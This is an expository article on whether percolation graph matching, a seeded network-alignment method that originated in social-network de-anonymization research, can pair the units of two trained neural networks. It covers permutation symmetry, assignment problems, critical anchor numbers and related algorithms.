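# Percolation graph matching as a way to align the units of two trained neural networks

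## Units, permutation symmetry and anchor pairs

Percolation graph matching is a method from network science for working out which nodes of one network correspond to which nodes of another. It starts from a few pairs known to correspond and spreads outward by pairing nodes whose neighbours are already paired. The two networks might be an email network and a social network with the same people in both. The question here is whether the method can also match the units of two trained neural networks, starting from a few pairs of units known to play the same role.

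### What a unit is

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed non-linear function, and sends on the result, which is called its activation for the given input. In convolutional image networks, it is natural to count channels instead, where a channel is one filter applied at every position of the image. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) use the word "unit" for both neurons and channels.

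Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study learned features instead. They get these from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that they train on the activations of the first. It takes the vector of activations $a$ at one place in the network and rewrites it approximately as

$$\hat a = \sum_j h_j d_j + b,$$

where each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, each $h_j$ is a non-negative number that is zero on most inputs, and $b$ is a constant. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call the pair $(h_j, d_j)$ a "latent" and keep "feature" for whatever property of the model the latent may have captured. Most of the literature says "feature" for both. Neurons and SAE features can each serve as the units in a matching problem.

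A unit's counterpart is the unit in the other network that plays the same role, if there is one. For SAE features, "the same role" could mean having the same direction, being active on the same inputs, or having the same effect on the model's output when removed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two criteria can disagree completely, even in SAEs that reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two features can share a direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active in proportion. The directions in two different models lie in different spaces, so only activations and effects can be compared between models.

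### Why researchers want correspondences

One reason to align two models is to save work. Interpretability researchers explain a model by training SAEs on it, describing each feature and checking the descriptions, and they repeat all of this for the next model. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call this a "transparency tax". They started from an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B whose features already had labels, ran the same texts through other models, and fitted a rotation between the two sets of activations. Using the Gemma feature labelled "Chess-related terminology and figures", they found a unit in layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to commentary on chess games. However, because the rotation relates whole spaces, it expresses each Llama unit as a mixture of labelled concepts rather than matching it to a single feature.

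Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved an entire SAE from a small language model to a larger one of the same family. The transferred SAE did poorly without further training. With further training, it reached about 90% explained variance using 30 to 50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch.

Researchers may also want to carry over an edit from one model to another. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, changes individual weights, for example by adding 0.02 to the connection from unit 17 to unit 340. In a new release of the model, unit 17 probably does something else. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, using two versions of the image model CLIP with the same architecture and different training data.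 They fine-tuned the first version to read photographed house numbers and added the resulting changes, index by index, to the second. The second version's accuracy on the task fell by 22 points from 45.97%. When they first reordered the changes to match its units, accuracy rose by 3.64 points. That is a modest gain, given that the fine-tuned first version scored above 95%. On a set of texture images, reordering made almost no difference (accuracy changed by −0.15 points without it and +0.21 with it).

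Edits to one model can also be transferred to another without pairing their units. If two models differ in depth and width, reordering units cannot make their shapes match. In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) therefore copy the effect of fine-tuning on the activations and solve for new weights that reproduce it. Transferring from a smaller to a larger vision model in this way raised accuracy by an average of 10.68 points over eight tasks. The method needs some sample inputs and does not show which units match.

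The remaining reason is scientific. Li and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points and got accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Such similar scores don't show whether the four networks had learned the same features or different ones that work equally well. To find out, the researchers reordered one network's units to match another's as closely as possible. They found a core of shared features, plus some rarer ones that only one of the networks had learned. The hypothesis that good models all learn the same representations is called strong model universality. Chen and colleagues think its strongest form is unlikely but see good evidence for weaker ones. The extent to which it is true limits every matching method, because no method can correctly match a unit that has no counterpart in the other network.

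### Permutation symmetry

Why not simply pair unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on? A very small network shows the trouble. It has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and without the constant offsets (biases) it computes

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x), \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

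Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each row of $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and the corresponding entry of $W_2$ is the weight from that unit to the output. For the input $x = (1, 2)$, the hidden units have activations 5, 1 and 3, and the output is $2\cdot 5 - 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3 = 12$.

Now swap the first two hidden units, taking their weights along. The matrix $P$ that performs the swap, and the new weights, are

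$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad PW_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2P^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden activations are now 1, 5 and 3, and the output is $-1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 5 + 1\cdot 3 = 12$, as before. (Swapping the rows of $W_1$ and forgetting about $W_2$ would give 0.) The same holds for any input and any reordering:

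$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result. The second works because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix, so the next layer undoes the reordering. If the network has biases, one reorders those of the hidden layer too. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), credits it to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

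Three hidden units have $3! = 6$ possible orders. A layer of 512 units has $512!$, a number with 1,167 digits, and for a network with several hidden layers the total is the product of the layers' factorials. Training starts from random weights and doesn't push a given role towards a given position, so independently trained networks end up with unrelated orders, and a unit's index carries no information about what the unit does. Models fine-tuned from a common base are an exception. Crisostomi (2026) explains in the thesis *Model Merging* that the base model's training has already largely fixed the arrangement of their neurons, which makes index-by-index comparison reasonable.

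A unit's connections carry information. In the example, the unit with incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weight −1 keeps those weights wherever it sits in the list, so one could recognise it by them.

Differences in scale make it harder to recognize units by their weights. With ReLU, one can double all the weights into a unit and halve all the weights out of it without changing the output. With tanh, one can flip the signs on both sides. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) cites a 1993 result that, for ordinary fully connected networks with generic weights, permutations and such activation-specific factors are the only changes that preserve the network's function on every input. The attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, allow much more. Zhao and colleagues show that one can mix the coordinates of the "query" vectors by any invertible matrix, as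 long as the "key" vectors get the compensating change. A single coordinate there has no fixed identity, so it makes little sense to look for its counterpart. Each trained SAE, by contrast, picks out definite directions, although the order of its features is as arbitrary as that of neurons because the reconstruction is a sum.

### Linear and quadratic assignment

With units as nodes and connections as edges, finding counterparts between two networks is a graph matching problem. In *Seeded Graph Matching*, Fishkind, Adali and colleagues (2018) define this problem as finding the one-to-one pairing of two graphs' nodes with the fewest "adjacency disagreements". A disagreement occurs when two nodes share an edge in one graph but their partners in the other do not. If the edges have weights, the goal is instead to minimise the squared differences between the weights of corresponding edges.

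It helps to start with an easier problem. Suppose one network has units a, b, c and d, the other has w, x, y and z, and each possible pair has a score for how well it fits, perhaps the correlation between the two units' activations on the same inputs. The scores here are invented.

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
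| d | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

There are 24 one-to-one pairings, and the goal is to find the one with the highest total score. Units a and b both score highest with w. Pairing a with w and b with y gives 1.6, while pairing a with y and b with w gives only 1.1, so the best pairing is a–w, b–y, c–x, d–z, with a total of 3.1. This is a linear assignment problem. Each pair's score doesn't depend on how the other units are paired, so the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, can find the best total quickly even for thousands of units.

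Without the table, we have only the edges. They form a ring in each graph: a–b–c–d and back to a in the first, and w–y–x–z and back to w in the second. Whether c–x is a good pair now depends on the other pairs. If b is paired with y, the edge between b and c maps to the edge between y and x, which supports pairing c with x. If b is paired with w, the same edge maps to w and x, which have no edge between them. A score therefore applies to two pairs together, not to one pair alone, which makes the task a quadratic assignment problem. This problem is NP-hard in general. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance efficiently, and Fishkind and colleagues report a consensus that none exists, so in practice people use approximations.

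Matching the units of two trained networks by their activations is a linear problem, since one can fill in the whole table by running the same inputs through both models. Matching them by their weights is usually quadratic. The three-unit network above is an exception because its inputs and output mean the same thing in any copy, so one can compare each hidden unit's weights to them directly. If the network has a second hidden layer, one can't compare the weights coming into that layer's units without knowing which first-layer units correspond across the two networks, and that is part of the problem to be solved. Crisostomi notes that the weight-based problem across all layers at once is NP-hard.

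### Anchor pairs

An anchor pair, or anchor, is a pair of units, one from each network, that the researcher treats as known to correspond. Network scientists call it a seed, but in machine learning that word more often means the number used to start a random number generator.

| Anchors | Pairings left | Pairings left with no disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 8 |
| a–w | 6 | 2 |
| a–w and b–y | 2 | 1 |
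| a–w and c–x | 2 | 2 |

Without anchors, eight different pairings fit the edges perfectly, because rotating a ring or turning it over preserves its edges. More computation can't determine which pairing is correct. The anchors a–w and b–y leave only two pairings. Matching c–x and d–z gives no disagreements, while matching c–z and d–x gives four, so the edges now determine the match. The position of the anchors matters as well as their number. If the two anchors are on opposite corners of the ring, b and d each touch both anchored nodes, as do y and z in the other ring, so the edges can't show whether b matches y or z.

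In a realistic layer, anchors help by giving neighbouring candidate pairs some evidence that doesn't depend on undecided pairs, not by shortening the list of candidates. Two anchors in a layer of 512 units still leave $510!$ pairings, a number with 1,162 digits. In the ring, c touches b but not a, and x touches y but not w, so c–x fits both anchors before d is matched. Around the anchors, the quadratic problem becomes linear. Percolation graph matching counts such shared neighbours and uses each newly accepted pair as evidence for the next. The algorithm cannot find the first anchors itself, so they have to be established by other means.

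## How percolation graph matching works and how many anchors it needs

The method grew out of attacks on privacy. Companies sometimes remove the names from a graph of which users know each other, then share it with advertisers or researchers. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, showed that an attacker can restore many of the names by matching that graph to another social network with some of the same members. The attacker first has to recognise a few people in both networks. They then take an unidentified person in one network and count, for each candidate in the other, how many of that person's contacts are already paired with the candidate's contacts. If one candidate clearly stands out, the attacker accepts the pair and uses it in later counts.

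The results depended sharply on the number of anchors. Narayanan and Shmatikov took two overlapping samples of a real social network, each with over 100,000 people, and deleted some of the edges from each. With too few anchors, the attack identified at most a few dozen people before it stopped. With enough anchors, it spread through the network, and adding more barely changed the share of people it identified. Nearly all of the change from failure to success happened between 15 and 45 anchors, though these numbers depend heavily on the graph and on how one chooses the anchors. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011), which describes how the same technique won a data science competition, compares the process to an epidemic that either dies out or reaches a large part of the population.

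The main test matched Flickr, with 3.3 million users, to Twitter, with 224,000. It began with 150 anchors, each with at least 80 contacts on Flickr. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the results on about 27,000 people they could recognise on both sites by username or real name. With people weighted by their number of contacts, the attack identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and left the other 57% unmatched. By the same weighting, about 72% of its matches were correct.

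This attack has several heuristics and settings that need tuning by trial and error, so it is hard to explain why the jump happens or predict where it will happen. *On the Performance of Percolation Graph Matching* (Yartseva and Grossglauser, 2013) replaced the attack with an algorithm simple enough to analyse mathematically.

### The algorithm

The algorithm works with pairs of nodes, one from each graph. Two pairs are neighbours if an edge joins their two nodes in each graph. The only setting is the threshold $r$, the number of marks a pair needs before the algorithm matches it.

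1. Start with the anchors as the matched pairs. None of them has been used yet.
2. Choose an unused matched pair and give one mark to each of its neighbouring pairs. If its two nodes have 5 and 4 neighbours, that makes 20 marks.
3. As soon as a pair has $r$ marks, match it permanently and discard all other candidates that contain either of its nodes. If several candidates for the same node qualify together, pick one at random.
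4. Go back to step 2, and stop when there are no unused matched pairs left.

In a small example with $r = 2$, the first graph has nodes a to f and the second has nodes A to F. True partners share a letter, but the algorithm isn't given the letters. Seven edges exist in both graphs: a–c, b–c, b–d, c–d, c–e, d–e and e–f. The edge a–e exists only in the first graph, and A–F exists only in the second. The anchors are a–A and b–B. The table lists the marks of pairs whose nodes are both still free.

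| Pair used | Pairs that gain a mark, with their new totals | New match |
|---|---|---|
| a–A | c–C 1, c–F 1, e–C 1, e–F 1 | none |
| b–B | c–C 2, c–D 1, d–C 1, d–D 1 | c–C |
| c–C | d–D 2, d–E 1, e–D 1, e–E 1 | d–D |
| d–D | e–E 2 | e–E |
| e–E | f–F 1 | none |

The algorithm finds three new pairs, all correct. The two extra edges give the wrong pair e–F only one mark, so it isn't matched. The correct pair f–F also stays unmatched, because f has only one neighbour in the first graph and the pair therefore can't get the two marks it needs.

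With $r = 3$, the same run would stop immediately because two anchors can give a pair at most two marks. With $r = 1$, the algorithm would make a mistake right after using a–A. Four candidate pairs would have enough marks, and it would match either c–C and e–F or c–F and e–C. Both options give e the wrong partner, and the wrong pair would then add marks to other pairs.

The basic algorithm can also match a pair too early. Suppose there are four anchors, the true pair x–X neighbours the last three, and the wrong pair x–Y neighbours the first two. After the algorithm uses two anchors, x–Y has two marks and x–X has one, so with $r = 2$ it permanently matches x–Y. Yartseva and Grossglauser therefore describe a deferred variant, which they used in their experiments. This variant uses every available matched pair before it makes a new match. It then matches only the pair with the most marks (here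 x–X, with three), uses that pair, and chooses again.

### Why true pairs collect marks faster

Analysing the algorithm requires a model of how the two graphs resemble each other, and the standard one is $G(n, p; s)$. It starts with a hidden graph of $n$ nodes, in which each possible edge exists with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each of the two observed graphs then keeps each hidden edge with probability $s$, also independently. For example, the hidden graph could be who really knows whom, and the observed graphs could be two websites that each record some of those relationships. The observed graphs are identical if $s = 1$, while at $s = 0.7$ an edge in one has a 70% chance of appearing in the other.

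Suppose the algorithm uses a correct pair k–K. A true pair i–I gets a mark if the edge between i and k appears in both observed graphs. The hidden edge has to exist, which has probability $p$, and both graphs have to keep it, which has probability $s^2$, so the true pair gets a mark with probability $ps^2$.

A wrong pair i–J gets a mark if the first graph has an edge between i and k and the second has an edge between J and K. These come from two different hidden edges, so the probability is $ps \times ps = (ps)^2$. A true pair is therefore more likely to get the mark by a factor of

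$$\frac{ps^2}{(ps)^2} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

In one of Yartseva and Grossglauser's simulations, $n$ is 10,000 and $p$ is $20/n$, or 0.002, so a node in the hidden graph has 20 neighbours on average. Each true pair is then 500 times as likely as each wrong pair to get a given mark. This advantage shrinks as graphs get denser and vanishes if every node is connected to every other ($p = 1$).

A factor of 500 sounds decisive, but there are about 10,000 wrong pairs for every true one. Among pairs with a single mark, wrong ones outnumber true ones by about 20 to 1. Requiring more marks changes this quickly, because the factor of $1/p$ applies to each mark. Early in a run, the number of wrong pairs with $r$ marks for each true pair with $r$ marks is roughly

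$$n \times p^r,$$

which is 20 for $r = 1$, but only 1/25 for $r = 2$ and 1/12,500 for $r = 3$.

### The critical anchor number

The algorithm has to keep finding new matches as well as get them right. Whether it does can be worked out using bootstrap percolation, which physicists introduced in 1979 as a simplified model of some magnetic systems. Some nodes of a graph start out active, and any other node becomes active once it has at least $r$ active neighbours. In *Bootstrap percolation on the random graph $G_{n,p}$*, Janson, Łuczak and colleagues (2010) worked out when the activity spreads through a random graph and when it dies out. Yartseva and Grossglauser saw that correct pairs behave in the same way. Whenever the algorithm uses one correct pair, each of the others independently gains a mark with probability $q = ps^2$, just as each node in a random graph with edge probability $q$ may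 neighbour a given active node. The 2010 theorem therefore applies as long as wrong matches are rare.

One can find the threshold with a short calculation. Suppose there are $m$ anchors and the algorithm has used $t$ correct pairs. Each remaining true pair has $qt$ marks on average. While this number is small, the chance that a true pair has at least $r$ marks is about $(qt)^r / r!$, so the total number of matched pairs is about

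$$m + n\,\frac{(qt)^r}{r!}.$$

The process stops when this total equals $t$, because the algorithm has then used every matched pair. To keep going it needs, at every $t$,

$$m > t - n\,\frac{(qt)^r}{r!}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of anchors needed to get past step $t$. At first it rises, because the algorithm uses up pairs faster than the marks produce new ones. Later it falls, because marks accumulate and new matches arrive faster and faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the position of the peak, the bottleneck of the whole process:

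$$t_c = \left(\frac{(r-1)!}{n q^r}\right)^{1/(r-1)}.$$

At this point the marks have produced $t_c/r$ new matches. The anchors have to make up the rest, so the critical anchor number is

$$m_c = \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)\left(\frac{(r-1)!}{n q^r}\right)^{1/(r-1)}.$$

For the graph with 10,000 nodes and $s = 0.9$, $q$ is 0.00162. With $r = 2$, the bottleneck comes after 38 used pairs. By then the marks have produced about 19 matches, so the algorithm needs another 19 pairs as anchors. Matching then speeds up, with about 118 true pairs having two marks after 100 used pairs and about 4,800 after 1,000. With only 10 anchors, the algorithm should stop at about 12 matched pairs. Janson and colleagues prove that a process that starts below the threshold ends with at most $r/(r-1)$ times as many active nodes as it started with, which is never more than double. Above the threshold, the process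 reaches all but a vanishing fraction of the graph.

The next table gives the formula's results for the same graph with different values of $r$ and $s$, along with the ratio of wrong to true pairs from the previous calculation.

| $r$ | Wrong pairs per true pair with $r$ marks, early on | $m_c$ at $s = 0.9$ | $m_c$ at $s = 0.8$ | $m_c$ at $s = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 19 | 31 | 52 |
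| 3 | 0.00008 | 145 | 206 | 307 |
| 4 | 0.00000016 | 332 | 455 | 650 |

If $r$ is too low, wrong pairs reach the threshold before the true ones, take their nodes, and spread misleading marks. If $r$ is too high, the algorithm makes few mistakes but runs out of pairs to match. Raising $r$ from two marks to three makes early mistakes about 500 times rarer in this graph but requires six to eight times as many anchors.

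Yartseva and Grossglauser simulated the cases in the $r = 2$ row. The number of matched pairs jumped when the number of anchors was close to the predicted 19, 31 and 52. When they divided the number of anchors by $m_c$, the three curves looked essentially the same. Fewer than 4% of the new matches were wrong. The error rate peaked just above the threshold, where the algorithm matches almost the whole graph on barely enough evidence.

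However, their proof doesn't cover this case because it requires $r$ to be at least 4. It needs $p$ to be well below $n^{-3/r}$ to keep wrong matches out, and $ps^2$ to be well above $1/n$ to let the process spread. Both conditions can hold only if $r$ is greater than 3. The simulated graph would fall outside the theorem even with $r = 4$, since its $p$ of 0.002 is above $10{,}000^{-3/4} = 0.001$. The good agreement at $r = 2$ was therefore an experimental finding, which later work has partly explained.

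For $r = 2$, the formula is easier to read in terms of the average number of neighbours in the hidden graph, $d = np$:

$$m_c = \frac{n}{2 d^2 s^4}.$$

Doubling the number of neighbours $d$ cuts the number of anchors needed to a quarter, while lowering $s$ from 0.9 to 0.7 nearly triples it. If $d$ and $s$ stay the same, the number of anchors needed grows in proportion to the size of the graph, so if 10,000 nodes need 19 anchors, a million need about 1,900.

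### Tests on real and artificial graphs

In real social networks, unlike in the random model, a few people have very many contacts, most have few, and friends of friends are often friends. Yartseva and Grossglauser first tested the method on the graph of friend and foe links on Slashdot, a technology news site, with 77,360 users and 546,487 links. They made two copies of the graph and kept each link in each copy with probability $s$. At $s = 0.9$, about 150 anchors, or 0.2% of the users, were enough for the matching to spread over most of the graph, with few errors when it did. The transition was less sharp than in the random graphs. For a random graph with the same number of nodes and links, the formula gives about 295 anchors, so the uneven structure of the real network seems to have helped.

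In this test, both copies still came from a single graph. For a harder test, they used e-mail traffic at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. Each node was an e-mail account, and an edge meant that two accounts had exchanged at least one message within a 15-week period. They matched the graph for weeks 8 to 22 to graphs for three earlier but overlapping periods. Each graph had roughly 60,000 accounts. The graph for the earliest period (weeks 3 to 17) shared 50,000 accounts and 160,000 edges with the graph for weeks 8 to 22, and the graph for the latest (weeks 7 to 21) shared 59,000 accounts and 207,000 edges with it.

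The algorithm did much worse here. It matched no more than about 20,000 pairs, and between roughly 15 and 50% of them were wrong, depending on the period and the number of anchors. There are two likely reasons. Accounts had only about seven contacts on average, so true pairs had little chance to collect marks. Some accounts also existed in only one of the graphs, and the algorithm can't tell that such a node has no partner, so it tries to match it anyway. (Missing counterparts also raise the number of anchors needed.)

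The algorithm failed the last test, in which Yartseva and Grossglauser scattered 10,000 points at random over a square and connected any two that were less than 0.01 of its side length apart. Even with 350 anchors, the algorithm matched fewer than 500 pairs, many of them wrong. They suggest that it works best on compact graphs, where every node is only a few steps from some anchor. In a graph that connects only nearby points, crossing the graph takes many steps, and most nodes are far from all the anchors.

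That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the graph was also very sparse, with only about three neighbours per node on average. According to the formula, an ordinary random graph that sparse needs about 770 anchors at $s = 0.9$, more than twice the largest number tried. A compact graph of the same density would probably have failed too.

### Starting from a handful of anchors

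When the basic algorithm gets stuck, it leaves a lot of evidence unused. Many true pairs have one mark, but so do many more wrong pairs. In *Growing a Graph Matching from a Handful of Seeds*, Kazemi, Hassani and Grossglauser (2015) use this evidence without deciding which pairs are right, by letting pairs spread marks before matching them.

Their main algorithm, ExpandWhenStuck, repeatedly matches the pair with the most marks, as long as it has at least two, and breaks ties in favour of pairs whose nodes have similar numbers of neighbours. When no such pair is left, all the unmatched neighbouring pairs of the matched pairs give out marks as if they were matched, and the algorithm goes back to matching.

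Most of these extra pairs are wrong. If two matched nodes each have four unmatched neighbours, and three of those neighbours are the same in both graphs, there are 16 candidate pairs, of which 3 are true. The other 13 can also give marks without doing much harm, because a true pair marks each other true pair with probability $ps^2$, while a wrong pair marks any given pair with a probability of only about $(ps)^2$. Marks from true pairs therefore accumulate on other true pairs, while marks from wrong pairs are spread over so many candidates that few get two of them.

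Kazemi and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler version of ExpandWhenStuck, in which the expansion happens only once, at the start. They assume the graph is sparse enough and the wrong pairs in the starting set are random. If the set has slightly more true pairs than the critical number for $r = 2$, the algorithm matches almost all the nodes with a vanishing share of errors, even if the number of wrong pairs in the set is proportional to $n$. This lowers the proven requirement from the critical number for $r = 4$ to that for $r = 2$, and the ratio between the two grows without limit as the graph gets larger. However, the guarantee now allows some errors, and there is no such proof for ExpandWhenStuck itself.

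In simulations on random graphs with a million nodes, 20 neighbours per node and $s = 0.9$, ExpandWhenStuck matched almost every node correctly from 8 anchors. The formula gives 1,906 for the basic algorithm. Kazemi and colleagues also tested Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, again making two copies and deleting links at random. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if the algorithm finds every true pair and makes no mistakes. With 5 anchors, ExpandWhenStuck scored 0.99 at $s = 0.9$ and 0.97 at $s = 0.7$, while the 2013 algorithm scored 0.05 and about 0.

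The choice of anchors makes a difference too. In artificial networks with a few very well-connected nodes, a single anchor was enough if it was the node with the most neighbours. One anchor also sufficed to match most of the nodes in the EPFL e-mail graphs, where the busiest accounts were the same in every period. (This score left out accounts with fewer than two contacts.)

Graphs built from different data were harder to match. Gowalla was a social network where users recorded the places they visited. Kazemi and colleagues built one graph from visits in even months and another from visits in odd months, connecting friends who had been to the same place. ExpandWhenStuck did better than the older methods, but even with 200 anchors its F1 score didn't get above about 0.8. This score covers only the 6,634 users with more than five connections in both graphs, who should be the easiest to match.

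In the master's thesis *Iterative Repair for Seeded Graph Matching*, Babayov (2022) tested ExpandWhenStuck on graphs that had less in common, with $s$ as low as 0.4. The results were very sensitive to $s$. A node with $d$ neighbours in the hidden graph keeps $s^2 d$ of them in both copies on average, so at $s = 0.4$ a node with 20 neighbours has about three left to collect marks from. In random graphs, the algorithm typically works if the average number of shared neighbours is above two. In real networks, where many nodes have few neighbours, it often failed to reach a large part of the graph. Real networks also had tightly connected groups in which wrong pairs got many marks because they shared many neighbours.

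In a random graph that Babayov examined in detail, the mistakes came at the beginning of the run, when there were few marks, and at the end, when only poorly connected nodes were left. The early mistakes are avoidable. A true pair may lose its node to a wrong pair and later collect far more marks than that pair, but by then the match is permanent. To correct this, Babayov runs the matching again from the original anchors, using the marks from the previous run as well as the new ones, and repeats this until the number of edges that agree stops growing. Narayanan and Shmatikov's earlier attack did something similar, revisiting its matches as new evidence came in.

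### Wider neighbourhoods and exact recovery

All these algorithms look only at direct neighbours. If anchors are rare, most nodes have none next to them but may have several two or three steps away. In *Seeded Graph Matching via Large Neighborhood Statistics*, Mossel and Xu (2018) match nodes by the anchors they share at greater distances.

Their estimates show how this works in the graph with 10,000 nodes, 20 neighbours per node and $s = 0.9$, when 100 of the nodes are anchors. Two true partners have about 16 direct neighbours in common, so on average they share only 0.16 anchors. At a distance of two steps, they have about $16.2^2 \approx 262$ nodes in common and share 2.6 anchors. Two nodes that aren't partners have about $18^4/10{,}000 \approx 10$ nodes in common at that distance and share 0.1 anchors. Two steps therefore separate true pairs from wrong ones much better than one. Three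 steps are too many, because the neighbourhoods then cover so much of the graph that both kinds of pair have thousands of nodes in common (roughly 4,300 for true pairs and 3,400 for wrong ones).

This doesn't save any anchors in a graph of this size, where percolation can start from 19. But the number it needs can grow more slowly as the graph gets larger. If the average number of neighbours increases only as fast as $\log n$, percolation with $r = 2$ needs a number of anchors proportional to $n/(\log n)^2$, which is almost proportional to $n$. Mossel and Xu's method needs only $n^{3\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ can be any small positive number. It also matches every node correctly, with a probability that approaches 1.

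In some denser graphs, a number of anchors proportional to $\log n$ is enough. However, the constants in the theorem are so large that at $n = 10{,}000$ it would require more anchors than there are nodes. The theorem also applies only to graphs with at most about 6% of all possible edges.

If two nodes have no edges that appear in both graphs, there is nothing to show which partner belongs to which. To match every node, the average number of shared neighbours, $nps^2$, therefore has to be greater than the natural logarithm of $n$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 nodes. The simulated graph averages 16.2 shared neighbours per node at $s = 0.9$ but only 9.8 at $s = 0.7$. Adding anchors doesn't remove this requirement unless they cover almost the entire graph.

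Fraiman and Nisenzon (2026), in *Exact Recovery for Seeded Graph Matching*, study that exception. They suppose that all but $n^{1-\alpha}$ of the nodes are anchors, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and write the average number of neighbours in the hidden graph as $\lambda \log n$. (Their graphs may also have two communities with different densities of edges inside and between them.) A node has no shared neighbours with a probability of about $n^{-\lambda s^2}$, so the expected number of such nodes among those left to match is about

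$$n^{1-\alpha} \times n^{-\lambda s^2} = n^{1-\alpha-\lambda s^2}.$$

This goes to zero if $\lambda s^2 > 1 - \alpha$ and grows if $\lambda s^2 < 1 - \alpha$. Fraiman and Nisenzon prove that above this threshold a fast algorithm matches all the remaining nodes correctly with probability approaching 1, and that below it no method that treats the unlabelled nodes alike can succeed more than about half the time. If 100 of the 10,000 nodes are left to match, $\alpha$ is 1/2, and the required number of shared neighbours falls from 9.2 to 4.6.

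The algorithm that achieves this is close to a single round of percolation. It gives each remaining pair one mark for every anchor that neighbours it, then solves a linear assignment problem to find the one-to-one pairing with the most total marks. The theorem is relevant mainly to the end of a successful percolation run, when nearly all the nodes have partners, although some of those matches may be wrong. It has little bearing on starting from a few anchors.

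On real data, matching the remaining nodes can be hard even when most nodes are anchors. Fraiman and Nisenzon gave their algorithm 90% of the nodes as anchors and measured its accuracy on the other 10%. It matched all of them correctly on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, where the two graphs were the chemical and electrical connections between the same 279 neurons. On e-mails between 184 people at the energy company Enron, it matched only 55% of the remaining people correctly. The seeded matching method of Fishkind and colleagues, which also uses the edges between unmatched nodes, matched 83% correctly.

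## What could serve as the graph of a trained network

Percolation spreads from anchors to their neighbours, so it needs a graph in which units have neighbours. Social networks come with such a graph, but it isn't obvious that trained neural networks have one. One can state the main objection to using percolation on them as a short argument:

1. Permutation symmetry erases the identity of the hidden units.
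2. Trained units have no fixed graph.
3. So there are no neighbourhoods for a matching to spread through.

Reordering the units in a layer changes their indices but preserves their connections. Dense layers lack a usable graph, but there are several ways to build one from weights or activations.

### Reordering removes names, not connections

If $P^{l}$ is the permutation that reorders layer $l$, the weight matrix between layers $l-1$ and $l$ becomes, as *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) writes it,

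$$\tilde W^{l} = P^{l}\, W^{l}\, (P^{l-1})^{\top}.$$

When units are reordered, each weight moves with the two units it joins, as in the three-unit example. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) relies on this to use whole networks as input to other networks. It represents each neuron as a node and each weight as a labelled edge, so all reorderings of a network give the same graph.

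Graph matching is meant for pairing the nodes of two graphs when their names can't be used. Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack matched Flickr users to Twitter users without their names, using the connections between users and some anchors, which are pairs already known to match.

A hidden unit's index does not identify its counterpart in another network, even when the two training runs are very similar. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They paired the units whose incoming weights were most similar and tested whether units with the same index tended to be paired. They found no evidence of this at any of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens (the word pieces that language models read).

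A reordered copy of a network has exactly the original weights, which corresponds to an edge retention of $s = 1$. Independently trained networks, however, differ in their weights as well as in the order of their units. Permutation symmetry doesn't determine how much the weights differ. That depends on training, so one has to measure it.

### Every unit in a dense layer has the same neighbours

In an ordinary fully connected network, each unit has a weight to every unit in the next layer, and hardly any of these weights are exactly zero. If every weight counts as an edge, $p$ is 1 between neighbouring layers, so the advantage of true pairs, a factor of $1/p$, disappears.

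Suppose two such networks have layers of 3,072 units, with two anchors in one of the layers. Each anchor marks every candidate pair in the next layer, so all 9,437,184 candidates have two marks, but only 3,072 of them are true pairs. With $r = 2$, the algorithm has to choose among the candidates at random, and a random one-to-one pairing gets one pair right on average, however large the layer is. More anchors don't help, because each one marks every candidate.

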